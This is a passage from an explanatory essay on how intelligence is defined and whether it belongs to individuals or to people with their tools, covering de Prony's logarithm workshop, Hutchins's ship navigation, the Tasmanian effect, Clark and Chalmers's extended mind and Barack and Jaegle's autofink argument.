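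Legg and Hutter think that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if limits are unavoidable, and wrong if they aren't, because it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful machine was intelligent merely because it had plenty of resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two for having a smaller brain. The rat example doesn't really address Wang's view, since he gives no extra credit for a small brain. He argues that people don't usually think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is more or less what AIXI does. The powerful machine is a better objection, because Wang has to say either that it isn't intelligent or that it would still meet problems too big for its resources.

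Wang also complains that an agent in Legg and Hutter's model can change its rewards but not its environment. This seems too strong. Their environments can respond to everything the agent has done, so a note it writes today can affect what it reads tomorrow. Only the rule by which the environment responds stays fixed.

Wang requires adaptation to happen "within the lifetime of a single system" and to depend on that system's own past. This excludes the evolution of a species, and resembles Romanes's test of whether an animal learns from its own experience. Unlike Romanes, Wang doesn't require a living organism, and he accepts that it makes sense to talk about the intelligence of groups. A laboratory that changed its methods after a failed experiment could presumably qualify. His definition therefore leaves open how large the system is. A person and a calculator might count as one, though it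 is hard to see how the calculator would help it adapt.

### Prediction and steering

Unlike Chollet and Wang, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't consider how a system arrives at its results when they call it intelligent. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use "intelligence" as a label for being very capable at "predicting and steering the world". Predicting is working out what will happen, and steering is acting to bring about a particular outcome.

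Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a precise definition is necessary. People made fire long before anyone understood its chemistry, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand it. If an AI did first-rate science thousands of times faster than the best human scientists, it would change the world even if critics said it wasn't truly intelligent.

Wang objects to definitions of this kind, which equate intelligence with the ability to solve problems. He says that if solving any problem counts, AI is just another name for automation. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants a definition to guide research. It matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the danger they have in mind depends on what a machine can do.

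Their definition doesn't restrict intelligence to individuals, since companies and armies also predict and steer. But they assume that human capability comes from the individual brain. They point out that over the last thirty years 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry have gone to humans and none to chimpanzees. This is good evidence that a human brain is necessary, since a chimpanzee with a laboratory still wouldn't win, but not that it is enough, because the winners also had laboratories, colleagues and the published work of earlier chemists.

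### A definition built on human tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) draw on the tests that psychologists use on people. They count an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult, a level they score as 100%.

The scoring follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three levels, with the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten domains, each worth 10% of the score: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term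 memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The 2026 paper still uses these domains.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would still get 9 points for the two, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could be generally intelligent. He says many current models cannot do this and use very long inputs or search an outside store "to fake persistence".

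The word "fake" implies that the store is not part of the system. If it is part of the system, then the system does retain information, much as Otto does with his notebook on Clark and Chalmers's view. A score of zero makes sense only if the examiner tests the model without the store, which is like withholding paper in the arithmetic part of Wechsler's test. The definition attributes intelligence to an AI, and a human test normally has one test-taker, so the definition assumes a single system. The rules of each test then have to determine what belongs to that system.

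*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. If a person chooses the questions, divides up the work and throws away the bad answers, some of the success may be due to that person.

### The definitions in use now

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six kinds of definition that might apply to both humans and machines. They equate intelligence with IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, or predicting. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of rewards, Wang in terms of adaptation, and Chollet in terms of efficient learning. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is closest to the IQ kind. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition fits partly under prediction and partly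 under problem solving.

This is one author's choice of candidates, and it doesn't show how many researchers use each. Chen also has his own definition to defend, in which intelligence combines accurate prediction of the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. He prefers it because prediction alone leaves out how a forecast leads to useful action. His definition is fairly close to prediction and steering.

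Chen assumes that intelligence belongs to an individual person or AI agent. By an AI agent he means a system with enough modules to perceive and move about as well as a human. He treats these modules as part of the agent, but says that they close the gap in perception and movement, not in intelligence. He also wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". When we compare two people, we usually assume that they have the same aids, or none. If the agent has a store of notes and a search engine, a fair comparison with a person would have to allow these to both or to neither.

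## How people have divided mental work among themselves and their tools

People divided mental work among themselves and their tools long before AI. In the 1790s, the French government ordered a new set of mathematical tables, one of the largest projects of this kind. People who had a lot of multiplying to do used logarithms, because the logarithms of two numbers add up to the logarithm of their product. To multiply 4,738 by 6,254, for example, they could look up the two logarithms, 3.675595 and 3.796158, add them to get 7.471753, and find in the table that this is the logarithm of about 29.63 million. This method replaces sixteen single-digit multiplications with three look-ups and one addition, but someone has to calculate the table first.

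### De Prony's workshop

The French revolutionary government was introducing decimal units and wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the national land survey, agreed to produce new ones, along with the logarithms of all the whole numbers up to 200,000. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a translation of an 1824 speech, he recalls realising that he would not live long enough to finish the job by the old methods. Then he found a copy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, and it fell open at the chapter on how workers make far more pins when each does only one step. De Prony decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins", by dividing the calculations into steps for different people.

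De Prony organised his workers into three groups. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out a few fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to produce starting numbers, which they wrote on the top line of large sheets with space for 100 lines. Another seventy or eighty people filled in the other 99 lines. They only needed to add, subtract and write figures legibly, and de Prony says that almost none of them had any idea of the theory behind the work.

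Each person in the largest group did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, so the group did at least 63,000 a day. De Prony says the tables took less than two years and contained about 2,300,000 numbers, of which at most 1% came directly from formulas. The workers calculated everything twice as a check. The astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre had the tables for several months, tested them in many ways, and praised their accuracy as much as their size.

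De Prony also reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people "who had the most limited intelligence". The English mathematician Charles Babbage gives a different version in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), in which the most accurate workers were those who knew the least arithmetic. Neither man gives error counts, and de Prony was recalling work from almost thirty years earlier. If he was right, perhaps the cleverer workers got bored or tried shortcuts.

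### How people who can only add can make a table

The third group could fill in tables of logarithms without understanding them because de Prony used the method of differences. A simpler formula, x² + x + 41, shows how the method works. Babbage used this formula to test his first calculating machine.

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
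| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The first difference is how much the value has risen since the line above. The second difference is how much the first difference has risen, and it is always 2. To find the next line, a clerk adds 2 to 8 to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. The formula gives the same answer, since 25 + 5 + 41 is 71. On the line after that, the first difference is 12 and the value is 83. The clerk can continue indefinitely without multiplying anything or seeing the formula.

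The person who chose the method has to know why it works. When x goes up by 1, the value of a formula such as x² + x goes up by 2x + 2. That increase grows by 2 each time, so the formula has a constant second difference. A formula with x³ as its highest power has a constant third difference, and so on for higher powers. Logarithms don't have a constant difference of any order, but a formula of this kind approximates them very closely over a short stretch of the table. De Prony's clerks therefore worked with several columns of differences, and the second group gave them new starting numbers before the inaccuracy could build up.

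Mistakes build up too. If the clerk writes 12 instead of 10 for the first difference, the value on that line is 2 too high, the next is 4 too high, and the tenth is 20 too high. This makes mistakes easy to detect, because someone who has calculated the last number on the page in advance only has to compare it with the clerk's.

The first forty numbers in this table, from 41 to 1,601, are all prime, meaning each is divisible only by itself and 1. Someone who only adds the differences has no reason to notice this.

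### From clerks to clocks

Babbage saw that a machine could do the third group's work, and in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* he explains how with three imaginary clocks, A, B and C. Each clock has one hand and a string, and when someone pulls the string, the clock strikes the number its hand points to. Every stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and every stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one. Babbage set his clocks to produce square numbers, but they would produce the table above if A started at 41, B at 2 and C at 2. A strikes 41. Then B strikes twice, which moves A to 43, and C strikes twice, which moves B to 4. In the next round, A strikes 43, and B's four strokes move A to 47.

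In a letter of 1822 about his first working machine, Babbage reports that it produced thirty numbers of the x² + x + 41 table in two and a half minutes. A friend writing the numbers down kept ahead of the machine at first, but once the numbers reached four figures, the machine was at least as fast. Babbage estimated that a larger engine would have cut de Prony's staff of calculators from 96 to 12, with almost all of the cuts coming from the third group.

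Babbage thought the main advantage of dividing labour was that an employer could buy exactly as much skill as each step needed. The man who whitened pins earned six shillings a day, while a boy who twisted wire for their heads earned fourpence halfpenny. Babbage calculated that the pins would have cost three and three quarter times as much if the whitener had done every step himself, even if he had worked just as fast as the usual workers. Paying a mathematician to do addition would be similarly wasteful.

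The historian Lorraine Daston argues in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) that educated people in the eighteenth century associated calculation with intelligence, but stopped doing so once the work was divided among unskilled workers and later given to machines. By the time Romanes wrote about calculating machines, he could assume that they weren't intelligent.

De Prony's workshop produced far more than any member could have alone. But the mathematicians in the first group understood the work well enough to derive any line of the tables, given enough time, so the workshop is a weak example of a group that understands something its members don't.

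### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how the bridge crew of a US Navy helicopter carrier kept track of the ship's position near land, where a mistake could put it aground. They worked out a new position every few minutes, usually from the directions to three landmarks.

Two sailors stood outside, one on each side of the ship. Between them they found three landmarks, such as lighthouses, through telescopic sights mounted on compasses, and read off each landmark's bearing, its direction as an angle from north. They reported the bearings by telephone to another sailor, who wrote them in a log. The plotter then drew a line through each landmark on the chart at the measured angle. The ship had to be on every line, so it was where the lines crossed. Two lines were enough to give a position, and the third was a check. If the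 three lines nearly met at a point, the measurements were probably good, but if they made a large triangle, at least one was wrong.

The plotter also estimated where the ship would be at the next fix, so that the team could choose the next landmarks. When fixes are three minutes apart, navigators can use a shortcut, adding two zeros to the ship's speed in knots to get the approximate distance in yards. This works because a ship travels about 100 yards in three minutes for every knot of speed, so a ship doing 12 knots will go about 1,200 yards.

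Hutchins argues that tools and methods like this turn a calculation into a job that people already do well, such as lining up marks or reading a number off a scale, rather than making people better at calculation. Paper helps with long multiplication in the same way.

Hutchins called his approach distributed cognition. He treated the sailors, their instruments and the chart as one system that takes in, stores and transforms information, and he argued that this system has cognitive properties that none of its members has. A sailor on the side of the ship knows the bearing of a lighthouse without knowing where the ship is. The plotter knows where the ship is only because other people measured the bearings and surveyors made the chart long before.

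This example alone doesn't support the claim very well, because the plotter ends up knowing the position. On the open sea, where fixes are less urgent, a single sailor does the whole job. Sailors also tend to start by taking bearings and learn the other jobs later, so an experienced plotter understands most of what the others do. As in de Prony's workshop, the team seems to divide the work mainly to save time.

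Hutchins has stronger evidence from a day when the main compass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The team could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but they had to add several corrections to turn each angle into a true bearing. At first they kept changing who added what, but they eventually settled into a stable and efficient division of labour. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991) argues that nobody designed this arrangement. It argues that each person adjusted to what the people next to them were doing, and that the team found the solution before any of its members recognised it.

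This is much closer to a team knowing something that no member knows. However, it is one incident, and the conclusion depends on Hutchins's interpretation of what the sailors said and did. He accepts that some of the changes came from conscious reflection. The sailors also knew how to add the corrections and what a true bearing was for, even though they hadn't planned how to organise themselves.

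### Engelbart's brick

Hutchins studied an existing system, while the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to design better ones. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart argues that people never tackle complex problems with their basic abilities alone. They can take only small mental steps, so they need ways to break large problems into small ones. He lists four kinds of help, which he calls augmentation means: artifacts (physical objects, including those for handling symbols), language, methods, and the training people need to use the other three. The system he wants to improve is therefore "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology".

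Engelbart gives the example of a person who has the same basic abilities as everyone else but comes from a society without cars or telephones. This person couldn't drive through traffic or make a phone call, but could learn to do both in steps. He concludes that what a person achieves intellectually is unlikely to be "intelligence limited", and expects most future gains to come from better augmentation means. He also recommends making the quickest improvements first, so that people can use them to make further improvements.

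*Augmenting Human Intellect* illustrates what happened when Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. He wanted readers to imagine people with brains as good as ours whose handiest writing tool was as awkward as a brick. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise than typing or ordinary handwriting, and anyone who tried to hurry had to write larger. Engelbart thought that people with only this tool would keep fewer records and calculate less, and that some might give up on difficult ideas.

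A brick attached to a pencil predictably makes writing slower. Engelbart's further argument, about how a civilisation would develop with such pencils, is speculation, though plausible. The experiment is still a good way to separate unaided ability from equipped performance, because the brick makes performance worse without changing the writer's brain. Engelbart did not measure how much native intelligence matters among people who all have ordinary pencils, a separate question that psychologists have since studied.

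Douglas Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a person, tools, language and methods. Together, he said, these show more of what we would call intelligence than an unaided person could, although the person's native intelligence is no greater than before.

### The collective brain

Most of Engelbart's augmentation means came from other people. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, argue that inventions in general come more from large, well-connected populations than from exceptional individuals. *Animal and human innovation*, a survey of research on problem-solving, calls this an especially strong claim because Muthukrishna and Henrich also say that social learning has raised human IQ.

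*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes innovation to small improvements, lucky accidents, and combinations of existing ideas. In this account, people innovate faster when they have more contact with each other, copy more accurately, and have a wider variety of ideas to draw on. Innovation therefore doesn't depend on any particular person, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron.

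People can improve a tool without understanding much about how it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person had a few attempts, then passed their last two arrangements on to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast didn't improve. Like Thorndike's cats, they could find what worked without knowing why, but they could also pass it on, which the cats could not.

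### How a population could lose a skill

If large populations accumulate skills, small ones might lose them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich says Tasmanians lost valuable skills and tools over the next 8,000 years or so, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

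He explains the loss with a mathematical model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, by luck or talent. A large population is more likely to include one of these few, and the next generation can then copy them. The average level of skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

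- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy. It is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
- β is how much the learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the way the model assumes learners' results are spread.

Suppose β is 1 and α is 7 for making a complicated net. In a population of 1,000, ln N is about 6.91, so the average skill rises by about 0.49 per generation. If the population falls to 300, ln N is about 5.70 and the average skill falls by about 0.72 per generation. But a simpler skill with an α of 4 would still improve by about 2.28 per generation in the population of 300. So the same people could get better at simple things while forgetting how to do complicated ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

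Small populations could also lose skills by chance, for example if the only two people who could build a certain kind of boat died in the same storm. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) call both kinds of loss the "Tasmanian effect" in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*.

### The objections from archaeology

The archaeological evidence for the Tasmanian effect is weak. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If people kept the harder skills and gave up an easy one, Henrich's model can't explain the loss.

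Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the model's assumptions. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best person available, and if everyone learned only from a parent, population size would make no difference to skill. The model also leaves out other ways people might respond to losing their experts. A group that had become worse at fishing with nets could practise more, trade for fish, or accept a smaller catch instead of giving up nets.

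They then found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two supported the theory, one covering 10 groups in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale farming and herding societies. The other six found no effect of population size after controlling for other factors. In four of those six, complexity was associated only with measures of environmental risk. Specialisation could also explain the two positive results, because larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice at difficult crafts. That explanation would still support the idea that dividing up work extends what people can do, since de Prony's workshop also depended on specialisation.

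Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that the model needs only some learners to copy the best. If people do this a tenth of the time and otherwise copy a parent, the change in skill is a tenth as large, but skill still rises or falls in the same cases. They argue that the studies of small-scale societies support this mixture, because people learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. This seems a good answer to the objection about parents.

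Henrich and colleagues also say that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory is about the number of people who share information, which could be far larger than one group if neighbouring groups are in regular contact. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there is no record of everyone who learned from one another in the past. A failure to find an effect could always mean that the researchers had misjudged who belonged to the population.

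They also point to experiments, including one in which Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from what others in their group had made. The larger groups lost less of what they had started with, improved it more often, and were more likely to keep making both items. The experiment shows that group size can have these effects in a computer game, but not that it caused changes over thousands of years.

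Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and say that little depends on this one case. The general theory could probably survive without it. But the case was the reason for the original model, and on the evidence Vaesen and colleagues present, it is a poor example of a population losing its most difficult skills. It seems safer to say that the number of people who learn from one another can affect which skills survive, but that nobody has shown how much it did in prehistory.

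### Achieving more and being intelligent

Even without the Tasmanian case, there is plenty of evidence that people achieve more when they share mental work with each other and with tools. But most of what de Prony, Hutchins and Engelbart describe is equipped performance, which doesn't settle whether the resulting systems are intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence is entirely inside people's heads could say that de Prony found a way to use a few people's intelligence to direct the work of many.

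Barack and Jaegle hold that intelligence is the ability to succeed at tasks. By that definition, the workshop was quite intelligent, at least at making tables. Wang's definition, which requires a system to adapt, would probably exclude the workshop's third group, because its members followed a fixed procedure until someone gave them another. They would have needed the mathematicians' help with any formula that the procedure didn't fit.

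The navigation team did adapt. It had a goal, it could tell from the size of the triangle on the chart how well it was doing, and it found a new way of working when the old one failed. A sceptic could reply that people who take the same short cut across a lawn also make a path that nobody planned, and we don't conclude that they have a collective mind. The comparison is imperfect, because the walkers needn't care whether there is a path, while the whole team was trying to find the ship's position. Still, each sailor was intelligent and was trying to make the arrangement work, which might be enough to explain why it did.

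A whole population is a less convincing candidate for intelligence. It can accumulate skills without having a goal of its own, much as a species accumulates adaptations, and Wang doesn't count the evolution of a species as intelligence. The comparison with neurons doesn't help much. Inventions may not depend on any particular inventor, but that doesn't show that the population is intelligent, since a beach doesn't depend on any particular grain of sand either.

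A system also doesn't know something just because it contains information that none of its members has noticed. A clerk could add up differences and write down forty prime numbers without anyone realising that they were prime. It would be odd to say that the clerk and the paper together knew this, because nothing in the system, including the clerk, could use the fact. The ship's position is different, because the crew used it to steer.

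Some recent writers still make the stronger claim. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) draws on distributed cognition to argue that intelligence emerges from the interaction between people, machines and their surroundings. He distinguishes this from the claim that people and machines perform better together, which he associates with the augmentation tradition. But Engelbart, who belonged to that tradition, had already said that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. Engelbart's brick shows only that tools affect performance. As with Shapiro's shovel, that alone doesn't make them part of what is intelligent.

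## The case that intelligence belongs to a person together with their tools

If better performance alone doesn't make a tool part of what is intelligent, a notebook must differ from a shovel in some other way. Clark and Chalmers look to the kind of work each tool does, since a notebook does work that memory would otherwise have to do and a shovel does work for the arms.

Clark and Chalmers take their first example from Tetris, a computer game where players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They imagine three people who have to judge whether a shape will fit. One turns the shape in their mind. Another can press a button that turns it on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer can. They argue that if turning the shape with the implant is thinking, so is turning it with the button, because the computation is much the same and only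 its location differs. They add that objecting to the button because of its location assumes the point in dispute.

Real players do use the button to think. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose research Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind, but about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to line it up. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to help someone think. Digging a hole usually isn't an epistemic action, so this is one difference between the button and the shovel. It can't be the whole difference, because someone who opens the curtains to see whether it is raining is also acting to find something out, and we don't normally say that the curtains do any of the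 thinking.

### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as processes, can lie partly outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition. He always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he learns, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too.

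Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without having them in mind. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook, because the notebook entry does for him what the stored memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers think the obvious alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, makes the explanation needlessly complicated. Otto uses the notebook for almost everything, so it would have to appear in the explanation of almost everything he does, whereas nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. They conclude that Twin Otto has a different belief from Otto, although nothing in his head is different.

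The Twin Otto case supports the argument less than it seems to. An opponent can say that Otto and Twin Otto both believe the museum is at whatever address is written in their notebooks, just as two tourists might trust different guidebooks equally and end up in different streets. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that Otto's actions can be explained more simply without mentioning the notebook. That claim is plausible while the notebook is usable, but if Otto left it out in the rain, we would need to mention it to explain what he did.

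Clark and Chalmers reply to several other supposed differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read it in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. Otto has to look at the page, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, which are still memories. Each reply shows fairly well that one difference isn't enough to deny Otto the belief, but all the differences together might still be enough.

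### When a tool counts

Not every written record is part of someone's mind, so Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what it says automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

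They regard the first three features as crucial and the fourth as arguable, because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for example through subliminal perception. They think a case becomes less clearly one of belief as it loses these features, and that some cases may have no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the internet would lack these features for most people, but they saw no reason in principle why another person couldn't have them. For example, a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about which meals they like.

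Clark and Chalmers say that if people could plug extra memory into their brains, the processes that used it would be cognitive for as long as it was plugged in. By the same reasoning, a borrowed sheet of paper could be part of a long multiplication while someone is writing on it, even though it wouldn't qualify as a store of their beliefs.

So far this argument isn't about intelligence, since Otto's notebook contains a museum's address, and knowing an address doesn't make anyone clever. But Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of a body and outside resources. If they are right, anything he can do with the notebook counts as his own ability. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the notebook would then be part of the agent, and a better notebook could make Otto more intelligent.

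### Tools that don't resemble the brain

Adams and Aizawa, and the philosopher Robert Rupert, have criticized the comparison between Otto and Inga by listing ways in which notebooks don't work like memories. One response is to stop claiming that notebooks and memories are alike. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a "second wave" of theorists, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, who argue that a tool can extend thinking by doing something the brain does badly or can't do at all.

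Her example, from Evelyn Tribble's research, is the actors at the Globe Theatre in London, who used props, the layout of the stage, diagrams of the plot and the positions of their own bodies to help them remember an enormous number of roles. These aids were useful because they were not much like memories in the brain. Sutton's *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity* describes many mental states and processes as hybrids, spread unevenly across biological and nonbiological parts. *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering* (Sutton, Harris and colleagues, 2010) makes a similar case for remembering and decision-making, where the parts can include other people.

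This version fits long multiplication better, because paper supplies the memory that people lack, but people still work out the single-digit products themselves. *From computers to cultivation* also uses multiplication on paper to illustrate how outside resources add to what the brain can do, and states that the aim isn't to treat all these resources as the same.

However, giving up the likeness also means giving up Clark and Chalmers's rule of thumb, which is to imagine the process inside the head and ask whether we would call it thinking. If a tool only has to complement the person, the shovel qualifies again, because it complements the arms. Some second-wave theorists answer that thinking can extend into a tool to a greater or lesser degree. Osler takes this view and quotes the philosopher Richard Heersmink's list of what the degree depends on, including how easily the person can get at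 the information, how much they trust it, how long they have used the tool, how personal it is to them, and how much it changes the way they think. Otto's notebook comes high on this scale, and a metro map used for a few days in a strange city comes lower.

Treating tools as part of a person to varying degrees seems more realistic than drawing a sharp boundary, but it makes it harder to say what is intelligent. An examiner has to decide whether to allow Otto's notebook in an exam. If the notebook is mostly, but not fully, part of Otto, there is no obvious way to give him most of the marks he earns by using it.

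### When the notebook is a chatbot

AI makes a tool's reliability more important. Osler imagines a man she calls LLM-Otto, who asks a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) The chatbot stores his earlier conversations, it is always on his phone, and he trusts it, so it scores highly on Heersmink's scale. One day it includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and he goes looking for it. Osler argues that because the chatbot was part of his remembering, the remembering itself has gone wrong, which is more than being given false information.

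Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions don't exclude the invented museum, because LLM-Otto relies on the chatbot constantly, can reach it easily and accepts what it produces. Only the fourth, that he has accepted the information before, excludes it. Clark and Chalmers could leave open whether this condition is necessary because Otto wrote the entries in his paper notebook himself, but someone who uses a chatbot as a memory needs to know. If a tool is part of an intelligent system, its mistakes are also the system's mistakes, and a person together with a bad tool they trust may be less intelligent than the person alone.

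Clark has also considered whether an AI system can itself have an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They stored 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, in a separate database rather than training the underlying language model on them. They split the text into 7,931 paragraphs and also into 1,086 longer sections. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest. It then adds 20 paragraphs or 5 sections to the question before passing it to the model.

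Digital Andy's answers depend on text outside the model, much as Otto's walk depended on his notebook. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended AI system, though they say the label seems plausible at first. So Clark, one of those colleagues and a leading defender of the extended mind, doesn't think that relying on an outside store is enough to make a system extended.

He also keeps the person at the centre of the system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On this view, Otto still holds the beliefs, but he consists of more than his body.

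### Why Barack and Jaegle call intelligence a disposition

Barack and Jaegle argue directly about intelligence, so they don't need a theory of belief or of what makes a process count as thinking. They start from the idea that intelligence is a kind of potential. A student who is good at maths, for example, could solve problems they have never seen. There is a minimum below which something has no potential at all, as with a rock and playing tennis. Above that minimum, potential comes in degrees, so someone who makes poor pancakes still has some disposition to make them.

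Barack and Jaegle reject the idea that intelligence is a particular mechanism. Two people's brains may differ a good deal without one person being more intelligent than the other, and an artificial neural network might be intelligent despite being quite unlike a brain. On their view, it is therefore enough to find out which system is disposed to succeed.

Barack and Jaegle use a battery, a copper wire and a socket for a light bulb to explain how to identify the system that has a disposition. When the three are connected, the system is disposed to light bulbs, because a bulb will light if someone screws it in. The battery alone is disposed to produce a current, the wire to conduct it, and the socket to pass it on to a bulb. Barack and Jaegle go through each part and each pair of parts, find that none is disposed to light bulbs, and conclude that only the whole system has that disposition.

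### The autofink test

To turn this into a general test, they use an idea from the philosopher C. B. Martin. He imagined a wire that can conduct electricity but goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. Philosophers use the term "fink" for anything that stops a disposition from showing itself in this way. Martin meant the example to show that something can have a disposition even though it would not display it when tested.

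Barack and Jaegle reply that real wires don't behave like this. When we ask what a glass would do if someone struck it, we mean glass as it actually is, not an imaginary material that hardens at the moment of impact. They accept that something added from outside can stop a disposition from showing itself, as a short circuit can stop the bulb from lighting. But they argue that nothing can be its own fink, or "autofink":

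1. If a system has a disposition to respond to something, then it would respond if that thing happened.
2. Suppose that some part of the system itself would always prevent the response.
3. Then the system would not respond.
4. So it never had the disposition.

A battery alone is not disposed to light bulbs, because it will not light one without a wire and a socket. If it did have that disposition, it would be an autofink, a thing whose own makeup prevents it from manifesting a disposition it has, and autofinks are impossible. Either the disposition doesn't exist or it belongs to a different system, here the battery together with the wire and the socket.

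Barack and Jaegle argue that a fink doesn't have to do anything, so a battery can prevent itself from lighting a bulb just by lacking a wire, odd as that may seem. Similarly, coffee may dispose someone to stay awake, but a lack of oxygen in the room will prevent them from doing so. In practice, then, applying the autofink test means checking whether the proposed system would do the job with nothing added.

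### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease who are trying to find their way. They adapted the cases from Clark and Chalmers but changed the names, so their Otto has no notebook.

| | Where he is | What he has | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | Manhattan | No aid | Wanders, but eventually reaches the Metropolitan Museum |
| Notto | Manhattan | A notebook | Gets where he is going efficiently |
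| Wotto | The woods | No aid, having lost his phone | Can't find his way back to his car |

Without his notebook, Notto would get around only as well as Otto, so Barack and Jaegle count the notebook as part of the system that navigates. Otto and Wotto both lack an aid, but Otto can still reach his destination by making random turns, because Manhattan's street grid limits where he can go. Wotto is in the woods, which have no such grid. Otto therefore can't navigate alone either, and the system that navigates is Otto-in-Manhattan.

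They think the same is true of every agent and every task, because no agent can do much without suitable surroundings. Any agent considered alone would therefore be an autofink. They conclude that intelligence always belongs to an agent-in-context, and that "Otto is intelligent" is short for a longer statement that includes where he is and what he has with him. Earlier generations often made that context. Beavers depend on dams, and people depend on streets, languages and tools that they didn't invent.

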